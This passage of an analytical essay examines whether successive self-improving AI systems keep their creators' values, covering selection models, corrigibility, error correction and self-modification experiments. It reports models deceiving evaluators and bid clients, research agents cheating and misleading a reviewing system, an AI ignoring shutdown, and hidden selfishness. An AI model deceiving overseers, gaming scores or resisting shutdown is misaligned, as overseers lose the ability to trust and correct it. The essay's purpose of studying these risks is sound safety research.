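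A stronger condition, η-locking, solves this. It requires that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that if fitness also has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to it.

Even a small η is enough. Suppose a program with a fitness of 10 makes a locked copy 1% of the time and otherwise produces failures, whose fitness is 1 and whose descendants are no better. Its locked copies make up 1% of the first generation, 9% of the second, 50% of the third and 91% of the fourth. The original program rarely produced a good successor, but this hardly matters once a few successors reliably copy a good design.

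Harris's model allows successors to be very different from their creators, but its main positive result requires some of them to be nearly identical. This requirement isn't very demanding for software. A company could keep the old program's files and run them again, though it would have to stop the copies from redesigning themselves. This suggests that inexact copying is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because selection can tolerate some inexact steps if there is a reliable way to save successful designs.

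But Harris proves that under this condition, locked programs take over the population, so in the long run almost all the AIs have stopped improving. A shrinking minority can keep finding better designs. The theorem also concerns the highest fitness *reachable* from the first program, and a different first program might have led to something much better or much worse.

### When human benefit follows fitness

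This is good for people only if fit programs are also beneficial. Harris treats a program's benefit as uncertain even when its fitness is known, and writes μ(*f*) for the average benefit of programs with fitness *f*. If η-locking holds, if fitness has an upper limit *f*\*, and if μ has no jumps or infinite values, then the expected benefit converges to μ(*f*\*).

The theorem establishes that benefit settles at a particular level, but that level can be low. Suppose μ(*f*) = *f*(10 − *f*) and the highest reachable fitness is 10. Benefit peaks at 25 when fitness is 5, but selection continues until fitness is 10 and benefit is 0.

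Catastrophe also remains possible if a few programs can do enormous harm. Harris illustrates this by letting the benefit be the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity when fitness is zero. A single program with zero fitness then outweighs all the others. Finite harm can also be enough. Suppose 1 program in a million does a billion points of damage and all the others produce 100 points of benefit each. The average is about −900, although almost every program is good. Denying the harmful program successors doesn't prevent this damage, because the program has already run once.

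The problem gets worse if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then receive so many resources that its successors far outnumber all earlier programs, including locked copies of older designs. If 10% of its successors are locked copies, 1% are even fitter and 89% are worthless, then about 89% of the next generation is worthless. Harris shows that this can happen in every generation while average fitness goes to infinity. He concludes that limiting the resources any program can receive may help.

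### Selection for deception

The people who assign fitness may also be wrong about which programs deserve it. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of two parts, one for real capability and one for deceiving the evaluators:

*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D

He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is no better or worse at designing capable successors. If capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 5, the highest possible fitness is 15, which requires both maximums. Under η-locking, with these limits, the population converges to a fitness of 15. Making the AIs more capable doesn't make deception unnecessary, because an AI that is already at 10 can still gain 5 by deceiving people.

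Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgment. AIs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling a human evaluator. This seems right, but selecting AIs by how well they prove theorems, for example, would not favor those that care about people, and human judgment may be the only way to measure some of what the first creator wants.

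The result also depends on the assumption that deception increases fitness. If auditors caught every deceptive AI and cut its funding, *f*_D would be highest for honest AIs, and by the same theorem selection would favour honesty. If auditors caught only clumsy deception, selection would favour AIs that deceive skilfully.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition encourages deception. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had six language models compete for contracts in 50 bidding scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and separately compared the bids with each bidder's true abilities. The bidders could reflect on a session and rewrite their own instructions. When they had permission to deceive, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it reflected and rewrote its instructions, and its bids contained more false claims.

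Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but that claim goes well beyond their experiment, which had one round of revision and didn't change the models' weights. The models hardly needed to learn deception, since at least 84% of sessions contained a falsehood when they made a single bid without explicit permission to deceive. In multi-round contests between Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max-Preview, explicit permission led to more deception, but the reported win rate was 66% with permission and 80% without it. This doesn't fit well with the assumption that deception simply adds to fitness.

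Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to each other's strategies, and they don't change how they design successors after watching what humans reward. They also can't merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. An AI that understood how people assigned fitness could design its successors to exploit this, and might do so much faster than selection alone would. The model also assumes humans keep control of the computing power.

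### Whether competition favours careless creators

If AIs themselves compete for resources, the values that spread will be the ones that help them win. Whether this continues indefinitely depends partly on how hard it is to align a successor.

In one scenario, called perfect delegation, AIs learn to design successors that share their values exactly, so the initial mix of values permanently determines the future. This also requires AIs with different values to grow at the same rate, since by the Price equation the mix would otherwise change. Supporters of the scenario argue that an AI that cares about the long run has a reason to compete as hard as any other now and use the resources it gains for its own values later. For example, an AI that values running a library could accumulate resources for a century before lending any books. If every AI did this, their values would not affect how fast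 they grew.

The opposing argument is that this answer ignores the work of aligning successors. An AI that wants its successors to share its values has to use time and resources to check them, while one that is happy for any successor to have power can skip the checks and try riskier designs. Salib's cautious AI, which won't build a successor it can't align, would fall behind an AI that didn't care about alignment.

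Suppose careless AIs double their resources every generation, while careful ones spend a fifth of theirs on checking and grow by a factor of only 1.6. Even if the careful AIs start with 99% of all resources, the careless ones have more than half after 21 generations. If checking takes only 1% of the careful AIs' resources, this takes about 460 generations. So the argument depends heavily on the share of resources that checking takes, which nobody knows. An AI that only copies its present design would need very little checking, but it would need more for an unfamiliar design, which may offer the largest gains.

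A further difficulty for the argument is that selection can favour carelessness only if it is passed on fairly accurately, and an AI that doesn't check its successors may well produce a careful one. With these growth rates, careless AIs have an advantage of σ = 2/1.6 = 1.25. If careful AIs always produce careful successors, Eigen's inequality implies that carelessness persists only if more than 80% of careless AIs' successors are also careless.

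Supporters of the argument recognise an opposing pressure, since agents that make similar successors have more descendants like themselves. They expect competition to settle on an intermediate level of fidelity, and they conjecture that this level would be lower where there are unclaimed resources or new kinds of design to explore, because moving first is worth more there. A single dominant AI might end the competition, though parts of that AI could still compete with each other. Supporters claim only that continued competition is plausible, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is either way.

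If they are right, an AI can't safely put off serving human values until it has won, because the lineages that win will tend to be ones that didn't devote resources to preserving their values. A paperclip maximiser would have the same trouble preserving its goal. The first creator might then do better to build successors whose lives and projects it would be glad to see succeed, as parents hope their children will do well without becoming copies of them. This would require preserving less of the creator's values, but competition could also change whatever made those successors worth having, so the creator would still need some of its values to survive.

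## Whether errors can be corrected faster than they arise

A lineage can keep its values close to the first creator's even if no copy is perfect, as long as somebody removes old errors while new ones arise. The agents that Tětek and colleagues studied could lose everything partly because no outsider corrected them. How much correction would help depends on how fast it removes errors compared with how fast new ones arise.

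### A simple model of correction

Let *d* be the distance between a successor's values and the first creator's. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and at 1 the successor does nothing the first creator wants. At each step of self-improvement, correction leaves a fraction *c* of the old error, and the step adds a new error *e*:

new *d* = *c* × old *d* + *e*

The error stops changing when correction removes as much as the step adds, which happens at *d* = *e*/(1 − *c*). The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *c* or *e* for a real lineage. Every row starts from a perfectly aligned AI and assumes the worst case, in which all the new errors point in the same direction.

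| New error per step (*e*) | Old error kept (*c*) | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | Error in the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.02 | 1 (no correction) | 0.2 | 1.0 | Keeps growing until nothing of value is left |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.199 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.02, then half as much at each step | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0 |

In this model, removing a tenth of the old error at each step is enough to make the total level off at 0.2, wherever the lineage starts. An AI that starts with an error of 0.5 is down to about 0.3 after 10 steps and keeps falling toward 0.2. One that starts with no error rises toward 0.2.

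In the last row, no copy is exact, yet the total peaks at 0.03 on the third step and then shrinks towards zero. This can happen even if the new errors shrink more slowly. Uncorrected errors of 0.01, 0.01/2, 0.01/3 and so on add up without limit, but with *c* at 0.9 the total is only about 0.001 after 100 steps.

In this model, inexact copying therefore sets an upper bound short of perfect alignment only if the error added at each step can't fall below some fixed positive amount. If every step adds at least 0.02 whatever anyone does, then no successor can have an error below 0.02, even if correction removes all the old error. The premise that no copy is exact doesn't establish such a minimum, since it implies only that each step adds some error.

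Weak correction can also keep the total error high. If *e* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.999, the error again approaches 1, but this doesn't set an upper bound on alignment if anyone could correct errors better.

### Values as an estimate

Omohundro's argument suggests that an ordinary agent would resist any correction of its goals. Value learning is one attempt to avoid this. The AI starts by assuming that it should serve human values and that it doesn't fully know what they are, so it treats its current values as an estimate to be improved. Roger Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes the process as roughly Bayesian: the AI assigns a probability to each hypothesis about human values and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

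Suppose a library's AI is 80% sure that lending a book nobody reads is as good as lending one somebody reads, and 20% sure that unread loans are worthless. It then sees the librarians choose a lending plan with few unread loans over one with many. It expects them to do this 90% of the time if unread loans are worthless, and 10% of the time if they aren't. One such choice raises the AI's probability that unread loans are worthless from 20% to 69%. A second raises it to 95%, and a third to 99.5%.

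The AI started out mostly wrong, and three observations corrected it. But if it had given the truth a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would have helped. It also has to be right about what the evidence means. If the librarians chose those plans only because the city council told them to, the AI would become almost certain of something false. One of Dearnaley's readers raises this problem, arguing that designers who can't specify good behaviour will also struggle to specify how an AI should infer values from behaviour. Dearnaley replies that the process converges as long as the starting assumptions aren't badly wrong, and that language models have very detailed ones because they learn from a vast amount of text about what people want. This is more reassuring about everyday preferences than about choices that no human has ever faced.

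A value learner also treats correction only as evidence. Once it believes it has nothing left to learn from people, it learns nothing from an order to shut down and may carry on. This would be fine if its estimate of their values were right, but if the estimate were wrong, *c* would rise to 1 with the error still there.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2017) proposes an approach that doesn't depend on the AI getting human values right. A corrigible system, in his broad sense of the word, helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix any mistakes, keeps them informed and in control, and makes sure that all of this continues. When somebody presses the off switch, the system turns off because its overseer wants it to, rather than because of a delicate balance of incentives.

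Christiano's main claim is that a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, while an ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own. If an ordinary agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it therefore passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent may also know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. For example, if an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to build a successor that follows all instructions.

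If he is right, corrigibility has a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which repeated correction leads towards full alignment. Christiano compares a lineage of such AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter, rather than along a balance beam. He adds that this holds only if the AIs don't jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

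The model can include this limit. Suppose *c* is 0.9 while the error is below 0.5, but any AI with a larger error resists correction, so that *c* becomes 1. With new errors of 0.02 at each step, the total error settles at 0.2, well inside the basin. But a single new error of 0.4 would then raise the total to about 0.6, and it would never shrink again. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a jump, the lineage has a 90% chance of staying in the basin for 100 steps, but only a 37% chance of staying for 1,000. For the lineage to have a decent chance of staying in forever, large errors have to become rarer over time. If the chance started at 1 in 1,000 and halved at every step, the total risk would be below 1 in 500.

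Christiano gives a reason to expect this. An AI doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them, and a smarter AI should find such predictions easier. He contrasts this with an AI that has long-term values of its own and cooperates only because cooperation serves them. That AI and its overseer could become adversaries if their values differed even slightly.

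Christiano attributes the main counterargument to Yudkowsky, who worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, so the AI wouldn't be reconsidering it as an explicit principle. This is possible, but it's a guess about how future systems will work. Christiano also concedes that some small changes to a mind would push it away from corrigibility, and that an AI that learns corrigibility from training could fail in situations unlike its training. All of this assumes that the overseer keeps giving good guidance. If an AI talks its overseer into a mistake, later corrections will steer the AI toward the wrong goal.

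### Why an agent would replace its own values

Dearnaley makes a more ambitious claim. He thinks that a sufficiently capable AI that starts out close enough to aligned would work out the need for value learning by itself, even if nobody designed it as a value learner. This would need three things:

1. The AI has to be willing to change its values, and to remain willing after each change.
2. The changes have to aim at what humans want, so the AI must already care about that to some extent.
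3. The changes have to make progress overall, without taking the AI out of the basin along the way. Dearnaley describes this as a large and difficult research project, which the AI and humans may have to carry out together.

The first requirement is difficult to meet because an agent judging by its current values will always favour keeping them. Suppose the library's AI counts an unread loan as 1 point and is considering a successor that counts it as 0. The successor would give up many unread loans to get a few more read ones, so the AI should reject it by its current values and accept it by the successor's. Both answers were predictable, so neither indicates which values are closer to what the librarians want.

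Dearnaley concludes that a smart enough agent would treat the choice between sets of values as a factual question about which set is closer to the one its creators would have given it if they had been more capable. It would see that consulting its own values is pointless here, and would gather evidence about people and its own design. It would also be very careful to keep humans alive, partly because it would need them for the research.

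But an agent has to want the answer to that question. Dearnaley argues that an AI is a constructed object, and that a constructed object's purpose is whatever its maker intended. One of his readers objects that "purpose" has two meanings, the reason somebody made a thing and the goal the thing itself pursues. An AI could understand that its goal isn't what its makers intended, and decide that the mismatch is their problem rather than its own. Dearnaley largely accepts this, replying that the hard part is getting an AI to act as though its purpose is to do what people want.

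This makes his conclusion weaker than it appears. An agent that cares most about serving its creators can willingly replace its estimate of their values, because it expects the new estimate to help it serve them better. The argument therefore shows only that an agent with the right top-level goal can correct the details. That's still useful, because its creators could get most of the details wrong as long as they got that goal right.

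Dearnaley expects an AI that cares about its creators and is only slightly selfish to agree that its selfishness is a construction flaw and remove it. A very selfish AI might accept that it was built wrong and be content to stay that way. Between these cases is a point where the AI's concern for its creators and its concern for itself balance, and this point forms part of the basin's edge. Others think that even a slightly selfish AI would protect its selfishness, or hide it if it expected its developers to replace it. Dearnaley also warns that language models learn from text by and about humans, who are selfish because they evolved, so training could easily leave a model outside the basin.

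He tried parts of the argument on GPT-4, which reproduced most of them but missed the point that an agent judging by its current values will always favour those values. He thought GPT-4 was close to the basin but perhaps not in it. GPT-4's ability to explain most of the argument is only weak evidence about whether the argument would motivate it.

### Flaws that an AI doesn't count as flaws

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a capable AI would fix its flaws, but only those it regards as flaws. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may become more dangerous rather than kinder. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either.

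They add that reflection could undo progress. If developers managed to give an AI something like human curiosity, the AI might, on reflection, replace it with a more efficient calculation of how much each piece of information is worth. In the model's terms, this AI's corrections would add to the error.

This argument is convincing for an AI that starts far from human values, but Christiano and Dearnaley don't expect such an AI to correct itself either. The disagreement is about how close to human values training puts an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs lack all the human motives that sometimes lead people to resolve inner conflicts kindly, while Christiano thinks developers only have to get close enough for the AI to correct itself.

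Nobody knows how close to aligned an AI must start for it to correct its remaining errors. Christiano calls the basin broad, while Dearnaley claims only that it is more than infinitesimally small. Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether human values, like corrigibility, have a basin. The basin could also be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. An AI that is wrong about how much the librarians like quiet can find out by asking them, but if it is wrong about whether it should ask, it may never find out, even if that error is tiny by any general measure.

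Sceptics argue that an AI can deviate in so many ways that correction is unlikely to work against all of them, even if it would probably work against any particular one. The usual reply is that the deviations aren't independent, and that training and self-modification change an AI in a fairly small number of typical ways. A basin would then have to cover only those. This reply is reasonable, but one of the typical ways might still be uncorrectable.

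### Flaws that nobody notices

Even a cooperative AI and a careful creator can correct only the errors that one of them detects. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the problem to designing a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up immediately, and the builders fix them. But the lake can't reproduce ocean waves or ten years of exposure to salt water, so to prepare for those the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. If they fix only what goes wrong on the lake, the ship probably won't survive.

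According to the essay, testing will quickly remove an AI's visible problems and then "run out of fuel" before it reaches the important ones, which appear only after the AI has run many research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about what it wants. Training makes this worse, because developers can remove a bad behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data, without knowing whether they have removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. Even an honest AI may be unable to help, because it can't report a desire that it would discover only in circumstances it hasn't been in yet.

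Suppose each step in the model still adds 0.02 of error, but the corrector can detect only 0.018 of it. With *c* at 0.9, the detectable error levels off at 0.18. The undetectable error grows by 0.002 at every step, overtakes the detectable error after about 90 steps, and would reach 1 by itself after 500. Anyone measuring the lineage would keep seeing an error of 0.18. Correcting the detectable error better wouldn't slow the growth of the undetectable error.

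The essay considers the reply that better tools for inspecting AIs would make more errors detectable, and that each fix improves the odds. It accepts this but predicts that the gains will run out quickly, and concludes that this route to highly capable AI is "near guaranteed to fail". The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, because the estimate comes from imagining flaws that would pass every test and informally judging how likely they are. The essay includes the caveat that somebody who looks for such flaws may overestimate the risk.

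Correcting errors is harder if AIs do it, since they may share the errors they are looking for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next and to assess whether it is safe. They argue that these assessments could be badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage them.

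One reason is that evidence from similar AIs isn't independent. Suppose ten research papers each support the conclusion that a successor is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 1 in 10 million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is about 1 in 5. AIs with the same weights and training are especially likely to share an assumption without anybody noticing. Bowkis and colleagues don't know of any existing method of supervising AI research that handles this well.

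Another of their reasons is that developers train AIs to produce research that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human judges miss. They add that AIs may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one example, an AI names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can tell from the name what the test is for.

Science has usually corrected its mistakes through further research. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't rely on this process for alignment, because acting on a wrong assessment could mean deploying a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. This is a serious objection to leaving correction until after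 deployment. It is a weaker objection to correcting errors between small steps of self-improvement, while the AI's mistakes are still survivable, though nobody can be sure at which step they will stop being so.

### Automated researchers and known failures

There is now some evidence on how well AIs correct failures that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures in other models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The study follows *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

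For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They couldn't see the test questions or use a stronger model to generate training data. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

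They scored each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of these shares across its benchmarks, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This kept the agents from scoring well by fixing only the easy parts of a failure.

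Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke such behaviour.

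Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers averaged 20%. That contrast is a bit misleading, because Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as direct.

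In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of around 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on a Petri test covering all ten failures. The released version, which had the full training, scored 72%. So a creator can substantially correct a somewhat more capable successor, at least when someone else specifies what to correct. However, the gap in ability was small, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

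These are encouraging values of *c* for errors that people have already identified. But *c* describes correction repeated at every step, while this study corrected each model once, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Correcting one failure can also make another worse, so Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten together.

The study provides much less evidence about errors that nobody has identified. Humans chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, so the agents always had a score to improve. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Several varied benchmarks evidently define a failure like sycophancy well enough for a fix to carry over to new tests of sycophancy. The results don't suggest that the same fix would correct a failure that no benchmark covers. The paper's title includes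 the word "well-characterized", which makes it more accurate than the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

A monitoring system found that the agents doing the correcting had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied partly on their written reasoning, which tended to reveal the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

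Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which new failures the next generation will have. This could reveal some otherwise undetected errors before they do harm, although it would work best for failures that resemble earlier ones.

They also expect correction to get slower. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Capabilities could then improve faster than alignment, because feedback on them is easier to get. If correction removed a twentieth of the old error at each step instead of a tenth, the long-run error in the model would double from 0.2 to 0.4, even if copying stayed as accurate.

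## What current AI systems do when they change themselves

How quickly people can correct an AI's errors matters more when AI helps build the next model. AI companies now use their own models for much of that work, although people still direct it.

### How much of AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates its research tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where nobody uses AI for the task, to level 5, where AI does the whole task without a human. Anthropic says Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least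 collaborates with people, and none was at level 5.

The index is only a prototype. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. So Anthropic relied on Claude to rate Claude's contribution. We also can't tell from the 26% figure whether Claude leads any of the work that shapes a new model's values.

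Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures are a useful start for assessing the argument that competition favours careless creators, which depends on a similar share, the fraction of resources used to check successors. But IT之家 also reports the company's caveat that safety research often needs less computing power than training, which makes the share a poor measure of effort.

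In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a newer estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly because it assists human researchers.

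These numbers are very uncertain. METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says more generally that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

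On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can use the model for alignment and security research immediately. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as which. The delay could still reduce the errors that pass to the next model, but only if someone finds them within the 14 days.

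These figures don't measure what happens to an AI's values. To measure that, researchers have to let a system change itself and examine the result.

### Six models rewriting their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts while their weights stayed fixed. Each model started with an empty prompt. It wrote a draft, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopted or rejected the draft. After adopting one, it left a message for the next version, which repeated the process. A run ended when the model declared that no further change would help or when the run reached a limit, normally 20 versions.

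The models worked under three instructions. In "freedom" mode they had no goal and could do anything with the tools, or nothing. In "happiness" mode they had to create a happier version of themselves, and in "improvement" mode a better one. The models decided what "happier" and "better" meant. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Stopped by choice: freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs | Drafts rejected |
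|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually after a few versions. They also tested more, averaging at least 14 conversations per version, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o. One Opus run ended after 19 test scenarios because the model found no clear failures to fix.

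Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. This is true of the Claude models and roughly true of GPT-4o, but the instruction made a big difference to the other models. Excluding the Claude models, 9 of 12 runs stopped in freedom mode, 3 of 12 in happiness mode and 1 of 12 in improvement mode. Stroganov acknowledges that with only three runs per combination of model and instruction, a single different result would change the stopping rate for that combination by 33 percentage points.

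The models that kept revising their prompts did so in different ways. Grok-4's three improvement runs, which a technical limit ended at version 18 or 19, mostly added items to a list of values. It once added the words "health literacy" to a line of its prompt and called the result "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1, when told to become happier, gave itself permission to feel glad, to like how it works and to relax into its constraints. One of its prompts reached 2,813 words. Another included the sentence "You are not here to optimize yourself", but the model kept making changes.

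In happiness mode, Gemini-3 Pro invented a series of characters, each of which criticised the one before. The Gardener rejected the Weaver because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. A later version found the Gardener's responsibilities a burden, and the Weaver returned a few versions after that. In one run, the Weaver appeared at versions 10, 14 and 19. These Weavers weren't identical, but if they had been, the steps between them couldn't all have been improvements under any consistent ranking. An agent can apparently return to a similar character while judging each change to be progress.

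A model stops changing itself when its own tests no longer identify worthwhile changes. Better tests might identify some, so stopping isn't evidence of an upper bound on alignment either.

### Whether the stated values lasted

To compare the values in the prompts, Stroganov used a language model to split the first and last prompts of each run into separate statements and label the value in each one. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. No model adopted a value directed at deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm.

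In the longest test, Stroganov extended a GPT-4o improvement run to 101 versions. The prompt stayed at around 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. The shared values were still there at the end, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects values to disappear after enough self-modification.

But the prompts were less stable than that result suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point after including them. Stroganov tracked only keywords between the first and last prompts, so the values could have drifted without the keywords changing. In happiness mode, GPT-4o's description of itself did drift. It first wrote that it didn't experience emotions in the human sense. By version 10 it had removed every reference to being an AI, and its final prompt described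 finding deep joy "in the boundless dance of existence".

A more basic problem is that Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A search for value words would count helpfulness as lost. Yet Sonnet's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with an earlier 50-word version, presumably because its training had already made it helpful. A model could also keep the word "honesty" in its prompt for 101 versions while lying more often.

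The fixed weights also limit what we can learn about a lineage from the experiment, because every version was the same network with a different prompt. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, without any self-modification, their answers were closer to their own final prompts than to those of other models. This suggests that the stated values came mostly from training. If so, the weights would have pulled each new prompt back towards the same values, much like a correction that removes part of the old error at every step. An AI that retrained its own weights might lose this correction.

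### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov also checked a sample of the changes that models made in improvement mode. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

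| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Gemini-3 Pro is missing because its base model was no longer available. Across the other five, the new version won 18 comparisons, the old version won 16, and 42 had no clear winner. All the models had approved these changes as improvements.

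Most of the Claude models' wins came from writing a first prompt to replace the empty one. Six comparisons between their later versions produced two wins, two losses and two ties. Even a first prompt beat the empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons across all five models. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer and more elaborate, but the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more focused answers the model gave with its earlier prompts.

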